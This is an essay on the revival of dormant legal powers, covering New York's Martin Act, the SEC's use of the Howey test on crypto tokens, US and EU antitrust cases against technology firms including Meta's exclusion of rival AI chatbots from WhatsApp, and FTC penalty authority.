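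New York allows six years to bring a fraud claim but three for a liability that exists only because a statute created it. In November 2012 the attorney general sued Credit Suisse under the Martin Act over securities it issued in 2006 and 2007, and argued that the six-year limit applied because the Act merely restated the common law of fraud. In June 2018 an appeals court disagreed and applied the three-year limit, because the Act covers conduct that the common law does not and requires no proof of intent or reliance. The breadth that made the Act attractive to prosecutors therefore also gave them less time to sue. The court sent a related claim under another state statute back to the trial judge.

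The legislature restored the six-year statute of limitations in August 2019 with a bill that the attorney general's office had proposed, according to Proskauer's *New York Establishes Six-Year Statute of Limitation*. Jones Day's *New York's Martin Act Restored to Full Strength* (2019) described the 2018 decision as "one of the few judicial constraints" on the Act.

On January 15, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James sued Robert Kramer, a former chief executive of the drug company Emergent BioSolutions, for insider trading. She alleges that in November 2020 he set up a plan to sell shares while he knew of undisclosed problems in making a Covid-19 vaccine, and that the sales, in January and February 2021, brought in about $10.1 million. Her claim would ordinarily have come too late under the old three-year limit. Emergent, which had approved the plan, paid $900,000 without admitting or denying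 the allegations.

Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Brings Unusual Insider Trading Action* (2026) objects that a company lawyer had reviewed the plan, and that James's grounds for jurisdiction, which include trades on the New York Stock Exchange, could cover a great many companies based elsewhere. In 2002 the SEC had not yet investigated Merrill's emails, but in Emergent's case it had already investigated and settled a lesser charge against the company over its disclosures. Kramer's lawyers at Miller & Chevalier say that both the SEC and the Justice Department chose not to pursue his trades. If so, James is asking a state court to punish conduct that federal enforcers examined and left alone. The Martin Act does not require her to prove the intent that they would have had to show.

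## A 1946 securities test and crypto tokens, 2017 to 2026

Anyone who offers a security to the public in the United States must either register the offer with the SEC, which means publishing detailed information about the business and its finances, or qualify for an exemption. In the mid-2010s software developers began raising money by selling digital tokens, which are entries on a shared online ledger called a blockchain. Few registered their offers. Whether a token sale counted as an offer of securities depended on a test that the Supreme Court set out in 1946. Courts had applied the test constantly since then, so it was never dormant, but the SEC did not publicly assert that it could apply to tokens until July 2017.

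### Orange groves and the four-part test

The Securities Act of 1933 covers stocks and bonds by name. It also covers any "investment contract", a phrase that Congress took from the states' blue-sky laws and left undefined. The U.S. Supreme Court defined it in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946).

The Howey company grew citrus fruit in Florida and offered about half of its new groves to the public in narrow strips. Many of the buyers were guests at its hotel. They could in principle look after their own trees, but 85 per cent of the acreage sold came with a service contract, usually for ten years, that gave a sister company full possession. That company tended the trees, pooled the fruit and paid each owner a share of the profits. The SEC sued because Howey had registered nothing, and the Court agreed that the land sales were sales of securities.

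Under *Howey*, an arrangement is an investment contract when people

1. invest money
2. in a common enterprise
3. and expect profits
4. from the efforts of others.

The Court's definition required profits to come "solely" from the efforts of others, but later courts relaxed that requirement. Justice Murphy, writing for the majority, called the definition "a flexible rather than a static principle". Justice Frankfurter dissented, quoting a finding that only 42 of 51 buyers had hired the sister company. He saw no sign that Congress meant the law to cover innocent deals merely because others might use similar ones to evade it.

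The definition was already familiar in 1946, when the Court listed ten lower-court cases that had used it. The Justice Department relied on it in its brief for *SEC v. Edwards*, a dispute over payphones that investors bought and leased back to the seller. The SEC won that case in the Supreme Court in 2004.

### Applying the test to The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. People connected with the German company Slock.it wrote the program. In April and May 2016, The DAO sold about 1.15 billion tokens for roughly 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million. Token holders were to vote on which projects to fund and share any earnings from them.

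On June 17, before the fund had backed any project, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and diverted about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund's holdings. Ethereum's developers wrote a change to the ledger that reversed the theft, and after most of the network adopted it, holders could recover their ether.

| Part of the test | Howey's groves | The DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Buyers paid by the acre | Buyers paid in ether, which has a cash value |
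| Common enterprise | The sister company pooled the fruit | The program pooled the ether |
| Expectation of profits | Salesmen cited a 20 per cent profit for one season | Promoters described returns on funded projects |
| Efforts of others | The sister company grew and sold the crop | Slock.it and the fund's "curators" managed it |

The last part of the test was the hardest to satisfy, because token holders had votes and could claim to run the fund themselves. The SEC thought the votes gave them little control. Curators chosen by Slock.it decided which proposals reached a vote, and the thousands of scattered, pseudonymous holders could hardly organise. The grove owners in the 1946 case had been in a similar position. They were free to hire another company, but a strip of an acre or so was rarely worth farming separately.

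### Why the SEC warned before it sued

On July 25, 2017, the SEC (2017) announced that The DAO's tokens were securities and that it would not charge anyone. It published its findings under section 21(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets it report on an investigation without bringing a case. It attributed its decision not to bring charges to "the facts and circumstances" and said it wanted to caution the industry. Davis Polk's *SEC Confirms That Some Initial Coin Offerings Are Illegal Unregistered Securities Offerings* (2017) also told clients that the SEC was warning others.

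Some of those circumstances are easy to guess. The fund was defunct and its investors could get their ether back, so a lawsuit would have recovered little. A report also reaches every other seller at once, much as the FTC's summaries of old cases did in the 1970s, and makes it harder for later sellers to claim they had no fair notice of the law. In a lawsuit, a judge might have rejected the SEC's reading, but nobody could appeal against the report. For the same reason, the reading would bind the industry only if courts adopted it.

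### Token sales and the Ripple ruling

Token sales continued to grow into 2018 despite the warning. The SEC first pursued small companies such as Munchee, a restaurant-review app that stopped its sale and refunded buyers in December 2017. It later sued Telegram, a messaging company that had raised $1.7 billion. A judge blocked delivery of Telegram's tokens in March 2020, and the company agreed to return more than $1.2 billion and pay an $18.5 million penalty. These cases were close to *Howey* because in each, a company had sold a new token directly to people who were paying for its future work.

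Ripple Labs was a more difficult target. Its token, XRP, had traded on public exchanges for years when the SEC sued the company and two of its executives on December 22, 2020, over what it called a $1.3 billion unregistered offering. Jay Clayton, the SEC chairman appointed by President Trump, left office the next day. The SEC therefore brought its first major suit over an established token under a Trump appointee, although the industry later blamed the enforcement campaign mainly on the Biden administration.

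In July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple's sales of about $729 million of XRP under contracts with hedge funds and other institutions were unregistered sales of securities, but that its sales of a similar amount on exchanges were not. Neither side of an exchange sale knew who the other was, so buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to a stranger. In her view, they therefore had no reason to expect profits from Ripple's efforts.

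The ruling protected professional investors but not the general public, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the law. Patterson Belknap's *SEC v. Ripple Labs* warned the crypto market against too much enthusiasm. Eighteen days after the ruling, Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, refused to draw Torres's distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, another token company.

The SEC asked Torres for permission to appeal early, and she refused in October 2023. According to Holland & Knight's *The Latest from the World of Ripple and Its (Ripple) Effects* (2023), she stressed that her earlier decision depended on a "heavily disputed factual record". That makes the decision harder to apply to other tokens. In August 2024 she imposed a penalty of $125,035,150 and a permanent injunction against further unregistered sales. She did not order Ripple to surrender its profits, because the SEC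 had not proved that investors were harmed, as Fenwick's *SEC v. Ripple Decision Makes Waves in Digital Assets Enforcement* explains.

### FTX and the Coinbase suit

In November 2022 FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, went bankrupt when customers tried to withdraw money it did not have. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had moved billions of dollars of customer deposits to his own trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

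The collapse of FTX explains only part of the enforcement that followed. The SEC had sued Ripple two years earlier, and Gary Gensler, who became chairman in April 2021, was saying that summer that many tokens were securities. Prosecutors also did not need *Howey* to convict someone who had taken his customers' money. FTX mainly strengthened the argument for registration, because registered brokers must keep customers' assets separate from their own and submit to inspection. By Patterson Belknap's count, the SEC had brought 24 crypto cases in 2023 when the Ripple ruling came.

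On June 6, 2023, the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange. It accused the company of operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency, according to NYU Law's *SEC Announces Dismissal of Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase* (2025). The SEC did not accuse Coinbase of fraud.

The suit took *Howey* further than the DAO report had. Coinbase mostly ran a market in which strangers resold tokens that other people had created. It argued that an investment contract required a contract between the buyer and the token's developers. In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the case go ahead but dismissed a claim about the company's wallet software. On January 7, 2025, she allowed Coinbase to appeal before trial, as Charltons Quantum records. The SEC dropped the case before an appeals court could rule on how the test applies to tokens traded on an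 exchange.

### The argument over regulation by enforcement

Critics call it "regulation by enforcement" when an agency makes policy through lawsuits instead of rules. Their strongest point is that crypto companies had no workable way to comply. Registration forms require details of a company's managers and accounts, which may not exist for a token that runs on software. A registered exchange could list only registered securities, so a crypto platform that registered would have had almost nothing to trade. Coinbase asked the SEC to write suitable rules in 2022. The SEC refused, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court found that it had not adequately explained why. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2025* (2025) quotes Commissioner Hester Peirce describing the SEC's record on crypto as one of "legal imprecision and commercial impracticality".

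Defenders reply that promoters will always invent schemes faster than an agency can write rules, and that Congress used a broad phrase for this reason. *Howey* was itself an enforcement suit, and the Court held that even an honest mistake about the law did not excuse the company. A year later, in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, the Court held that an agency may generally choose whether to proceed by rules or by individual cases. Crypto companies had also been publicly warned in 2017. The SEC won against Telegram, Terraform and the smaller LBRY, and an early ruling let most of its case against Coinbase proceed.

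The defenders have the better argument on sales by a token's own makers, because judges repeatedly agreed with the SEC. Exchange trading is less clear, since two judges in the same courthouse disagreed and no appeals court settled the question. The critics are right that a route to compliance was missing. The SEC could have created one with its existing power to grant exemptions, and in August 2026 it proposed to do so.

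### The reversal of 2025

Crypto political committees spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, and Coinbase alone contributed $75 million, according to Manatt's *SEC Strategy Shift*. Trump won, and Gensler left on inauguration day. The next day, the new acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, announced a Crypto Task Force led by Peirce.

The SEC dropped the Coinbase case on February 27, 2025, citing the task force's pending work (SEC, 2025). Uyeda complained that earlier commissions had expressed their views on crypto through enforcement "without engaging the general public". SKrypto's *SEC v. Coinbase. SEC Leaves the Field* quotes the SEC's description of the decision as an exercise of its discretion. The SEC's reasons did not include a finding that Coinbase had obeyed the law.

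The SEC dropped cases against several other large crypto companies around the same time. It also closed an inquiry into the trading app Robinhood, after formally telling the company's crypto business in May 2024 to expect charges. Reed Smith's *End of an Era* reports that Peirce welcomed the Coinbase dismissal but added that it "does not signal an end" to enforcement in appropriate cases.

Only the officials changed between June 2023 and February 2025. The statute, the *Howey* test and the facts about Coinbase stayed the same. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, Coinbase's customers had little hope of getting a court to make the SEC continue its case. Roosevelt's revival of the Sherman Act lasted longer, partly because he took *Northern Securities* to the Supreme Court and left his successors a precedent. The SEC had no appellate ruling on tokens that would have made its retreat harder to defend.

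The SEC's final judgment against Ripple proved much harder to undo. In 2025 the SEC and Ripple jointly asked Torres to lift the injunction and cut the penalty to $50 million, and she refused. Both sides dropped their appeals on August 7 (SEC, *Ripple Labs, Inc., Bradley Garlinghouse, and Christian A. Larsen*, 2025), leaving the full penalty and the injunction in force (PYMNTS, *Ripple and SEC End Legal Battle by Dropping Appeals*). Corso's *Ripple Exits SEC Case With An Injunction Still Over Its Head* (2025) notes that Ripple therefore remains exposed if a later SEC is less friendly.

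### Private suits, new rules and a stalled bill

Coinbase's customers can still sue under the same laws, but over far fewer trades. In a class action over 60 tokens, the plaintiffs have to show that Coinbase was legally the seller. On July 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled in *Underwood v. Coinbase Global, Inc.* that it was not the seller when it matched one customer's order with another's. Those trades made up about 99.97 per cent of the volume. Claims over the rest, at least $178 million of tokens that Coinbase sold from its own stock, can go forward under federal and state law. The court has yet to decide whether any of the tokens are securities.

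States have their own securities laws too. Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase in April 2025, within two months of the SEC's withdrawal.

The SEC itself turned to writing rules, and on August 18, 2026, under its new chairman, Paul Atkins, it proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which would create two exemptions from registration. A start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years, and a larger issuer up to $75 million in a year, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) and EconoTimes' *SEC Sets Oct. 20 Deadline for Comments on Crypto Offering Plan* (2026). According to Randall's *Atkins* (2026), the proposal also has a safe harbour from being classed as a security at all. The exemptions would keep *Howey* in place, since a sale needs an exemption only if it involves a security.

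Rules would be harder to undo than a policy of not suing, because the SEC must normally give notice and invite comments before repealing them. A later commission could still repeal them, and Atkins himself said that Congress had to provide the lasting framework.

The main bill, the CLARITY Act, would divide authority over tokens between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. A token could pass from the first agency to the second once its blockchain was certified as "mature" (Amendment, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*). The House passed the bill in July 2025. *CLARITY Act Stalls* (Mathew, 2026) reported that it lacked the 60 votes it needed in the Senate because of disputes over ethics rules, decentralised finance (trading through software without a company in the middle) and interest payments on stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a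 currency such as the dollar. On September 15, 2026, the Senate failed to advance it (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026).

Atkins has continued without it. In September the SEC adopted an "innovation exemption" for tokenised securities, such as shares recorded on a blockchain. By December he wanted staff to start formal rulemaking on such securities in the coming months, according to CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026). Until Congress acts, a future SEC could bring a case like the one against Coinbase under the same 1933 definition of a security.

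## Antitrust powers and digital firms, 1998 to 2026

In May 1998 the Justice Department, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. They relied on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the ban on monopolising that the government had also used against Standard Oil. The department did not bring such a case against another technology giant until it sued Google in October 2020. It sued American Airlines and a maker of artificial teeth in 1999, but between then and the Google suit it brought only one traditional monopolisation case, against a Texas hospital in 2011. The FTC, which can challenge monopolies under its own statute, was slightly more active and sued Intel in 2009.

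### Why the gap lasted so long

In June 2001 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, unanimously upheld the trial judge's finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by using contracts to keep a rival web browser off new computers. But the court threw out his order to split the company in two. That September the Justice Department, now under President George W. Bush, stopped seeking a breakup, and it settled the case two months later.

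Later rulings made such cases look riskier. In 2004 the Supreme Court warned in *Verizon v. Trinko* that judges who mistake hard competition for monopolising can discourage the conduct that antitrust law protects. The department adopted a narrow view of Section 2 in a 2008 report. Christine Varney, President Obama's first antitrust chief, withdrew the report in May 2009 and promised vigorous enforcement, but this change in stated policy was evidently not enough to produce a large case.

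The FTC investigated Google for almost two years, and some of the agency's staff recommended suing over several practices. In January 2013 the commissioners closed the inquiry into whether Google favoured its own services in search results, and accepted voluntary promises from Google on some other complaints.

### What had changed by 2020

Academic opinion began to shift first. In 2017 Lina Khan, then a law student, published *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, which became the best-known attack on the prevailing approach, in which courts and agencies mostly looked for harm to consumers through higher prices. Khan argued that this test could not detect the power of a company that kept prices low while rivals came to depend on its warehouses and website. Critics dismissed this school of thought as "hipster antitrust", and they had a point that it offered judges no equally simple test to replace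 the old one.

Politicians in both parties reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed breaking up the largest technology companies in March 2019. Many Republicans distrusted the same companies because they believed search engines and social networks suppressed conservative views. Josh Hawley, as Missouri's Republican attorney general, had opened an investigation of Google in 2017. In September 2019 the attorneys general of 48 states joined an inquiry led by Texas.

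A House subcommittee under David Cicilline, a Democrat, began its own investigation in June 2019 and collected about 1.3 million documents. Its report, published on October 6, 2020, concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google held monopoly power. The Justice Department sued Google two weeks later, too soon for the report to have supplied the case. The investigation probably mattered more because it put pressure on the department to act, as did the prospect that the states would sue alone.

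New evidence explains less of the timing, because the industry had known for years about the contracts at the core of the suit, under which Google paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine. European regulators had fined Google in 2018 over related conduct on Android phones. Politics may have determined the exact date. *The New York Times* reported that Attorney General William Barr had overruled career lawyers who wanted more time. The suit was filed two weeks before an election, with only Republican state attorneys general as co-plaintiffs. A broader group of states filed a second suit that December.

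### The outcome of the Google cases

The first Trump administration filed the search case against Google, and the Biden administration took it to trial in 2023. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google, which had paid $26.3 billion in 2021 alone for default placement and similar deals, had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search. The second Trump administration later argued for a breakup.

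In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and told Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep paying for default placement. He gave weight to the arrival of generative AI products, which had become unexpected competitors to Google since the government sued.

Both sides appealed. Enforcers want the D.C. Circuit to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google replies that competition on the merits is never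 illegal. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

A second federal case, over Google's tools for selling online advertising, ended much the same way. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had broken the law, but in an order made public in September 2026 she declined to make it sell the business. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now left Google's "dangerous competitive weapons" in its hands. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, but his complaint fits the wider record. By the count in Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, federal agencies had by then failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large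 technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. The government can still prove violations of the Sherman Act, but judges have become reluctant to order breakups, the strongest remedy.

### Shared directors and OpenAI's board

Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, unless the competing sales are small. Someone who sits on both boards can pass plans or prices between the companies, or discourage each from competing aggressively with the other. Congress thought this risk serious enough that the government does not have to prove any harm. The usual remedy is only that the person resigns from one of the boards.

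For decades officials enforced the ban mainly when a merger happened to bring a shared director to their attention. One exception came in 2009, when Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, left Apple's board during an FTC inquiry and another shared director, Arthur Levinson, left Google's. Public companies name their directors in their annual filings, so enforcers could have looked for shared directors at any time.

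Jonathan Kanter, who became head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in November 2021, announced in April 2022 that the division would search across the economy for violations of the ban on one person serving on the boards of competing companies. That October, seven directors resigned from five boards after the department raised concerns. Several represented investment firms, which often place people on the boards of many companies in one industry. The department treated a firm as the director when different people represented it on competing boards, which extended the ban beyond individuals.

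In August 2023 the FTC, now chaired by Khan, brought what it called its first formal Section 8 case in 40 years. The investment firm Quantum Energy was to receive a seat on the board of the gas producer EQT as part of a sale, but it also had interests in competing producers. The settlement barred Quantum from taking the seat. The FTC applied Section 8 even though the statute refers to corporations and Quantum was not one. Because the companies settled, no judge ruled on that reading, and the 2022 resignations had not led to a ruling either.

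The ban then became relevant to frontier AI. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. It then obtained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which let it attend meetings and see confidential information. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, amid scrutiny by American and European competition authorities. Apple had reportedly been about to become an observer as part of a deal to put ChatGPT on its devices, but it never did.

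Microsoft said it left because OpenAI's new board had made progress and no longer needed an observer. Microsoft's annual report, filed three weeks later, named OpenAI as a competitor for the first time. Section 8 applies only to competitors, so the change is relevant, but it does not prove that the law forced Microsoft out. No agency had sued, and the text of Section 8 does not mention observers. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department disputed that observers were exempt, in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Microsoft had left by then, so the agencies had no decision of their own to support their position.

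### How Europe's emergency power fell idle

European investigations into whether a company has broken competition rules last almost four years on average, according to a study for the European Commission that Tech Policy Press cites. The Commission opened its case over Google's shopping service in 2010, and the last appeal ended in 2024. Interim measures, the Commission's term for orders that take effect during an investigation, can stop a company from driving out its rivals before the case is over.

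The original 1962 regulation did not mention interim measures. In 1980 the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, held in *Camera Care* that the Commission had the power to impose them anyway, because it could not do its job without it. Kadar (2019), in *Interim Measures under Regulation 1/2003*, lists nine uses from 1982 to 2001. The last was against IMS Health, a supplier of data on medicine sales. The Commission ordered it to let rivals license its map dividing Germany into sales areas, and a court suspended the order. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that this experience contributed to the long period without interim measures that followed.

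A new regulation wrote the power down in Article 8, but with limits. The Commission must find

- an infringement "prima facie", that is, at first sight, and
- urgency, because of a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition.

Earlier, serious damage to the complainant could be enough. The law firm Dechert argues that the new wording narrowed the power, because harm to one rival was no longer enough and complainants could not formally apply. The regulation took effect in 2004, and the Commission did not use the article for 15 years.

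### Broadcom, 2019

Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner from 2014, had publicly discussed the tool since at least 2017, when she noted in an interview that the French authority used it regularly (Fortune, 2019). In March 2019 a panel of experts advising the British government also recommended using it more. Thomas Vinje, a lawyer who had represented opponents of Google, said the EU's technology cases had "all been for naught" because the decisions came too late, according to Competition Policy International.

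Vestager's target, Broadcom, was less famous than Google. It made about half of the world's main chips for television set-top boxes and internet modems. In late 2018 the Commission heard that Broadcom was tying customers to itself, and it opened an investigation that October. It found six contracts that required manufacturers to buy only or mostly from Broadcom, or rewarded them for doing so. Vestager said in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on Commission decision to impose interim measures* that the case also relied on many internal documents from Broadcom's customers and competitors.

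The Commission considered the case urgent because telecom and cable companies were about to invite bids for many contracts and a new Wi-Fi standard was coming. Chipmakers that missed that round might leave the market, and their high fixed costs would make a return unlikely. On October 16, 2019, the Commission ordered Broadcom to stop applying the clauses within 30 days, for up to three years.

Broadcom then offered to change its contracts, and in October 2020 the Commission made these commitments binding for seven years and closed the case. The commitments covered more products and customers than the interim order had. Vestager got what she wanted quickly, but without a finding that Broadcom had broken the law or a judgment on the revived power. She called the interim order "a sign of things to come" and said she did not expect to wait another 18 years for the next one. A successor issued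 it a little under seven years after the Broadcom order.

### Meta and rival chatbots, 2025 to 2026

Companies use a software connection called the WhatsApp for Business API to talk to customers on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. AI assistants such as ChatGPT also used it, so people could message them there. On October 15, 2025, Meta announced terms that would, from January 15, 2026, shut out every general-purpose assistant except its own.

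Italy's competition authority acted first. It had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta was abusing its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp, and it widened the case in November to cover the new terms. On December 24, it ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy, ten weeks after the company had announced them. Meta called the decision "fundamentally flawed" and said chatbots had strained systems that were not built for them (Reuters, *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots*, 2025). But the authority had evidence that chatbot messages made up less than 1 per cent of traffic, and that OpenAI had offered to contribute to the costs and received no answer (Ferrari, Hirst and Crofts, *WhatsApp ordered by Italy to suspend ban on AI chatbots*, 2025).

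The Commission opened its own case in December for the rest of the European Economic Area. After it sent Meta formal objections, Meta readmitted the assistants in March 2026, for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee was high enough to amount to the same ban. On June 9 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025.

In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission argued that Meta had refused access to an infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". The wording follows a 2025 Court of Justice ruling on Google's Android Auto, which also began with an Italian case. Normally a dominant company must share its property only if rivals cannot do without it. The court held that this condition does not apply where the company built a platform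 for others to use. The Commission therefore did not have to show that ChatGPT could not do without WhatsApp, which would have been hard because ChatGPT has its own popular app.

Teresa Ribera, Vestager's successor, acknowledged that the Commission seldom uses the power. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, argued that regulators had acted too slowly in earlier technology markets and should not repeat the mistake in AI. She added that Meta only had to go back to its earlier practice. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and breaking it could cost Meta up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover.

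Meta said the Commission had decided that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" could use a paid service for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta's point about who benefits has some force, because half of the complainants were American AI companies. It is a weaker answer to the legal charge, because Meta had provided the same access for free until it changed its terms, and its own assistant competed with the ones it removed.

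Italy closed its case on June 8, the day before the EU order. The Commission had extended its investigation to Italian territory in April, which ended the national authority's jurisdiction over the case, according to MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026). Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. In October the Commission published its full decision, in which it rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fees had restored real access.

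If Meta pursues its appeal to judgment, the case will be the first full judicial test of Article 8. It may also affect new legislation, because the Commission has been reviewing the 2003 regulation and in 2025 put forward, as one option, allowing interim measures without a full hearing (Paul Weiss, 2025). A win for the Commission would make it harder to argue that the present test is too strict. It would not settle whether the procedure is fast enough, since even in this urgent case rivals were shut out or faced the fee for nearly five months.

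### Illumina, Grail and small mergers

The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if the companies' turnover meets certain thresholds. Deals below those thresholds fall to the national authorities, whose own thresholds they may also miss. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets a member state refer such a deal to the Commission anyway. Its drafters had in mind countries such as the Netherlands, which had no merger law in 1989. Once nearly every member state had one, the Commission discouraged states from referring deals that they could not review themselves.

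Turnover is a poor measure of the importance of a start-up that has sold little. Economists had been studying "killer acquisitions", in which a drug company buys a future competitor to shut down its product. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated that these made up between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the pharmaceutical acquisitions they examined. On September 11, 2020, Vestager announced that the Commission would start accepting referrals of deals below the national thresholds.

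Ten days later Illumina, the leading maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $8 billion for Grail, which was developing a blood test to detect many cancers early. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal required no approval there. After a complaint, the Commission wrote to the member states inviting them to refer the deal. France did so in March 2021, five other countries joined, and the Commission accepted in April.

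The Commission worried that Illumina could charge rival test makers more for the machines they needed, or delay their supplies. Illumina wanted to sell Grail's test, so this was not the killer acquisition that the economists described. Illumina completed the purchase in August 2021, while the review was still under way. The Commission prohibited the deal in September 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million the next year for not waiting.

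The General Court accepted the new use of Article 22 in July 2022, but the Court of Justice overruled it on September 3, 2024. The article's wording allowed the Commission's reading, but the judges concluded from its history and purpose that it did not let the Commission review a deal that the referring state had no power to review. Thresholds exist because companies need to know in advance whether a deal requires approval, and legislators can change them if they miss important deals. The Commission had described its move as a change of practice, but the court treated it as an extension of the Commission's jurisdiction.

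The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine. The ruling came too late to save the merger, because Illumina had spun off Grail in June 2024 under pressure from both the FTC and the Commission.

The judgment soon affected an AI case. In March 2024 Microsoft had hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its technology. Seven member states asked the Commission to review this as a merger. They withdrew their requests after the ruling, and the Commission dropped the matter. The Commission continued to accept referrals from countries with the power to call in deals below their usual thresholds, which several have adopted. Italy used such a power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a maker of software for managing AI chips. The Commission cleared the deal that December, but Nvidia still challenged the referral in court.

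### Revival without a crash

These powers came back into use largely because people who had argued for years that enforcement was too timid gained the offices that could change it. Khan went from criticising the FTC's approach to chairing the agency in four years. Crises played little part, since no market collapsed before the Google suit and no scandal comparable to the Merrill Lynch emails preceded the search for shared directors. Kanter and Vestager both announced their plans months or years before using the powers, whereas Spitzer's action against Merrill had surprised even the SEC.

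Officials were willing to use both powers before the sudden events that determined which companies faced them. Kanter had revived Section 8 before the fight over Altman's job, which probably led to Microsoft getting the observer seat at OpenAI that worried regulators. Vestager had revived interim measures before Meta's new terms gave the Commission a chatbot market to protect.

A regulator that revives a power slowly can choose a strong first case and move faster in later ones. The Commission took a year to get from opening its Broadcom investigation to an interim order, and six months with Meta. But advance notice does not strengthen a weak reading of the law. Illumina won even though it signed its deal after Vestager's announcement.

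## Consumer protection powers revived since 2021

In October 2021, in his last days as an FTC commissioner, Rohit Chopra helped revive the agency's Penalty Offense Authority, under which an old order against one company can expose others to fines. In April 2022, as director of the CFPB, he invoked its neglected power to examine risky nonbank financial companies. In February 2022, Texas first sued under its law on face scans and fingerprints, which had been in force for more than twelve years.

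### How an order against one company can expose another

In the early 1970s the FTC usually ordered a company that deceived its customers to stop, but let it keep the money. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the agency, called these orders "scandalously weak". The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 gave the FTC several ways to obtain money. One was the Penalty Offense Authority, which applies to companies that knowingly engage in a practice the FTC has already condemned in a contested order against someone else. Sending a company a notice that summarises the earlier case makes it hard for the company to deny that it knew. Chopra and Levine explain that the FTC refers a violation to the Justice Department, which can sue for penalties. If the department does nothing for 45 days, the FTC can sue on its own.

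Companies have strong defences. A court considers the facts afresh, including whether the new conduct resembles the old. Either side can demand a jury on whether a violation occurred. The company can also argue that the FTC was wrong in the original case, a right that Congress clarified in 1994. But the earlier orders never expire.

The FTC also does not have to calculate how much anyone lost. The judge sets the penalty by weighing the company's culpability, its record and its ability to pay. The maximum per violation was $43,792 in 2021. If a court counted one violation for each student, a college that misled 5,000 students would face a theoretical maximum of about $219 million. By contrast, after the FTC's 2019 settlement with the University of Phoenix, 147,000 students received refunds averaging $340, though a year's tuition had cost at least $7,400.

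### Early use and abandonment

Miles Kirkpatrick, a former FTC chairman, suggested calling the new provision the "instant penalty" section. The FTC sent notices to car rental firms, franchisers and cosmetics companies, among others, and pursued companies as large as Sears, Roebuck. Patricia Bailey, a Republican commissioner, told Congress in 1982 that most recipients had complied quickly and at low cost.

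By then the agency was in retreat. Congress had objected mainly to its ambitious rules, including the proposed limits on children's advertising, and briefly let its funding lapse in 1980. The penalty power was not the target, but it lost its supporters when James Miller became chairman in 1981 and turned the agency towards small scams. Some members of Congress from both parties opposed his changes, so the retreat was not simply Congress's doing.

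In 1988 a federal appeals court made the power harder to use. It held, in a case against the car dealer Hopkins Dodge, that an old order could support penalties only if the FTC had specifically found the practice unfair or deceptive. The FTC reopened two old credit cases to supply the missing finding, but gave up in 1990 after concluding that Congress had not meant every breach of the credit disclosure rules to count as unfair or deceptive. The agency had already stopped using the power before the ruling, which gave later officials another reason not to revive it.

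### The loss of refunds and the notices of 2021

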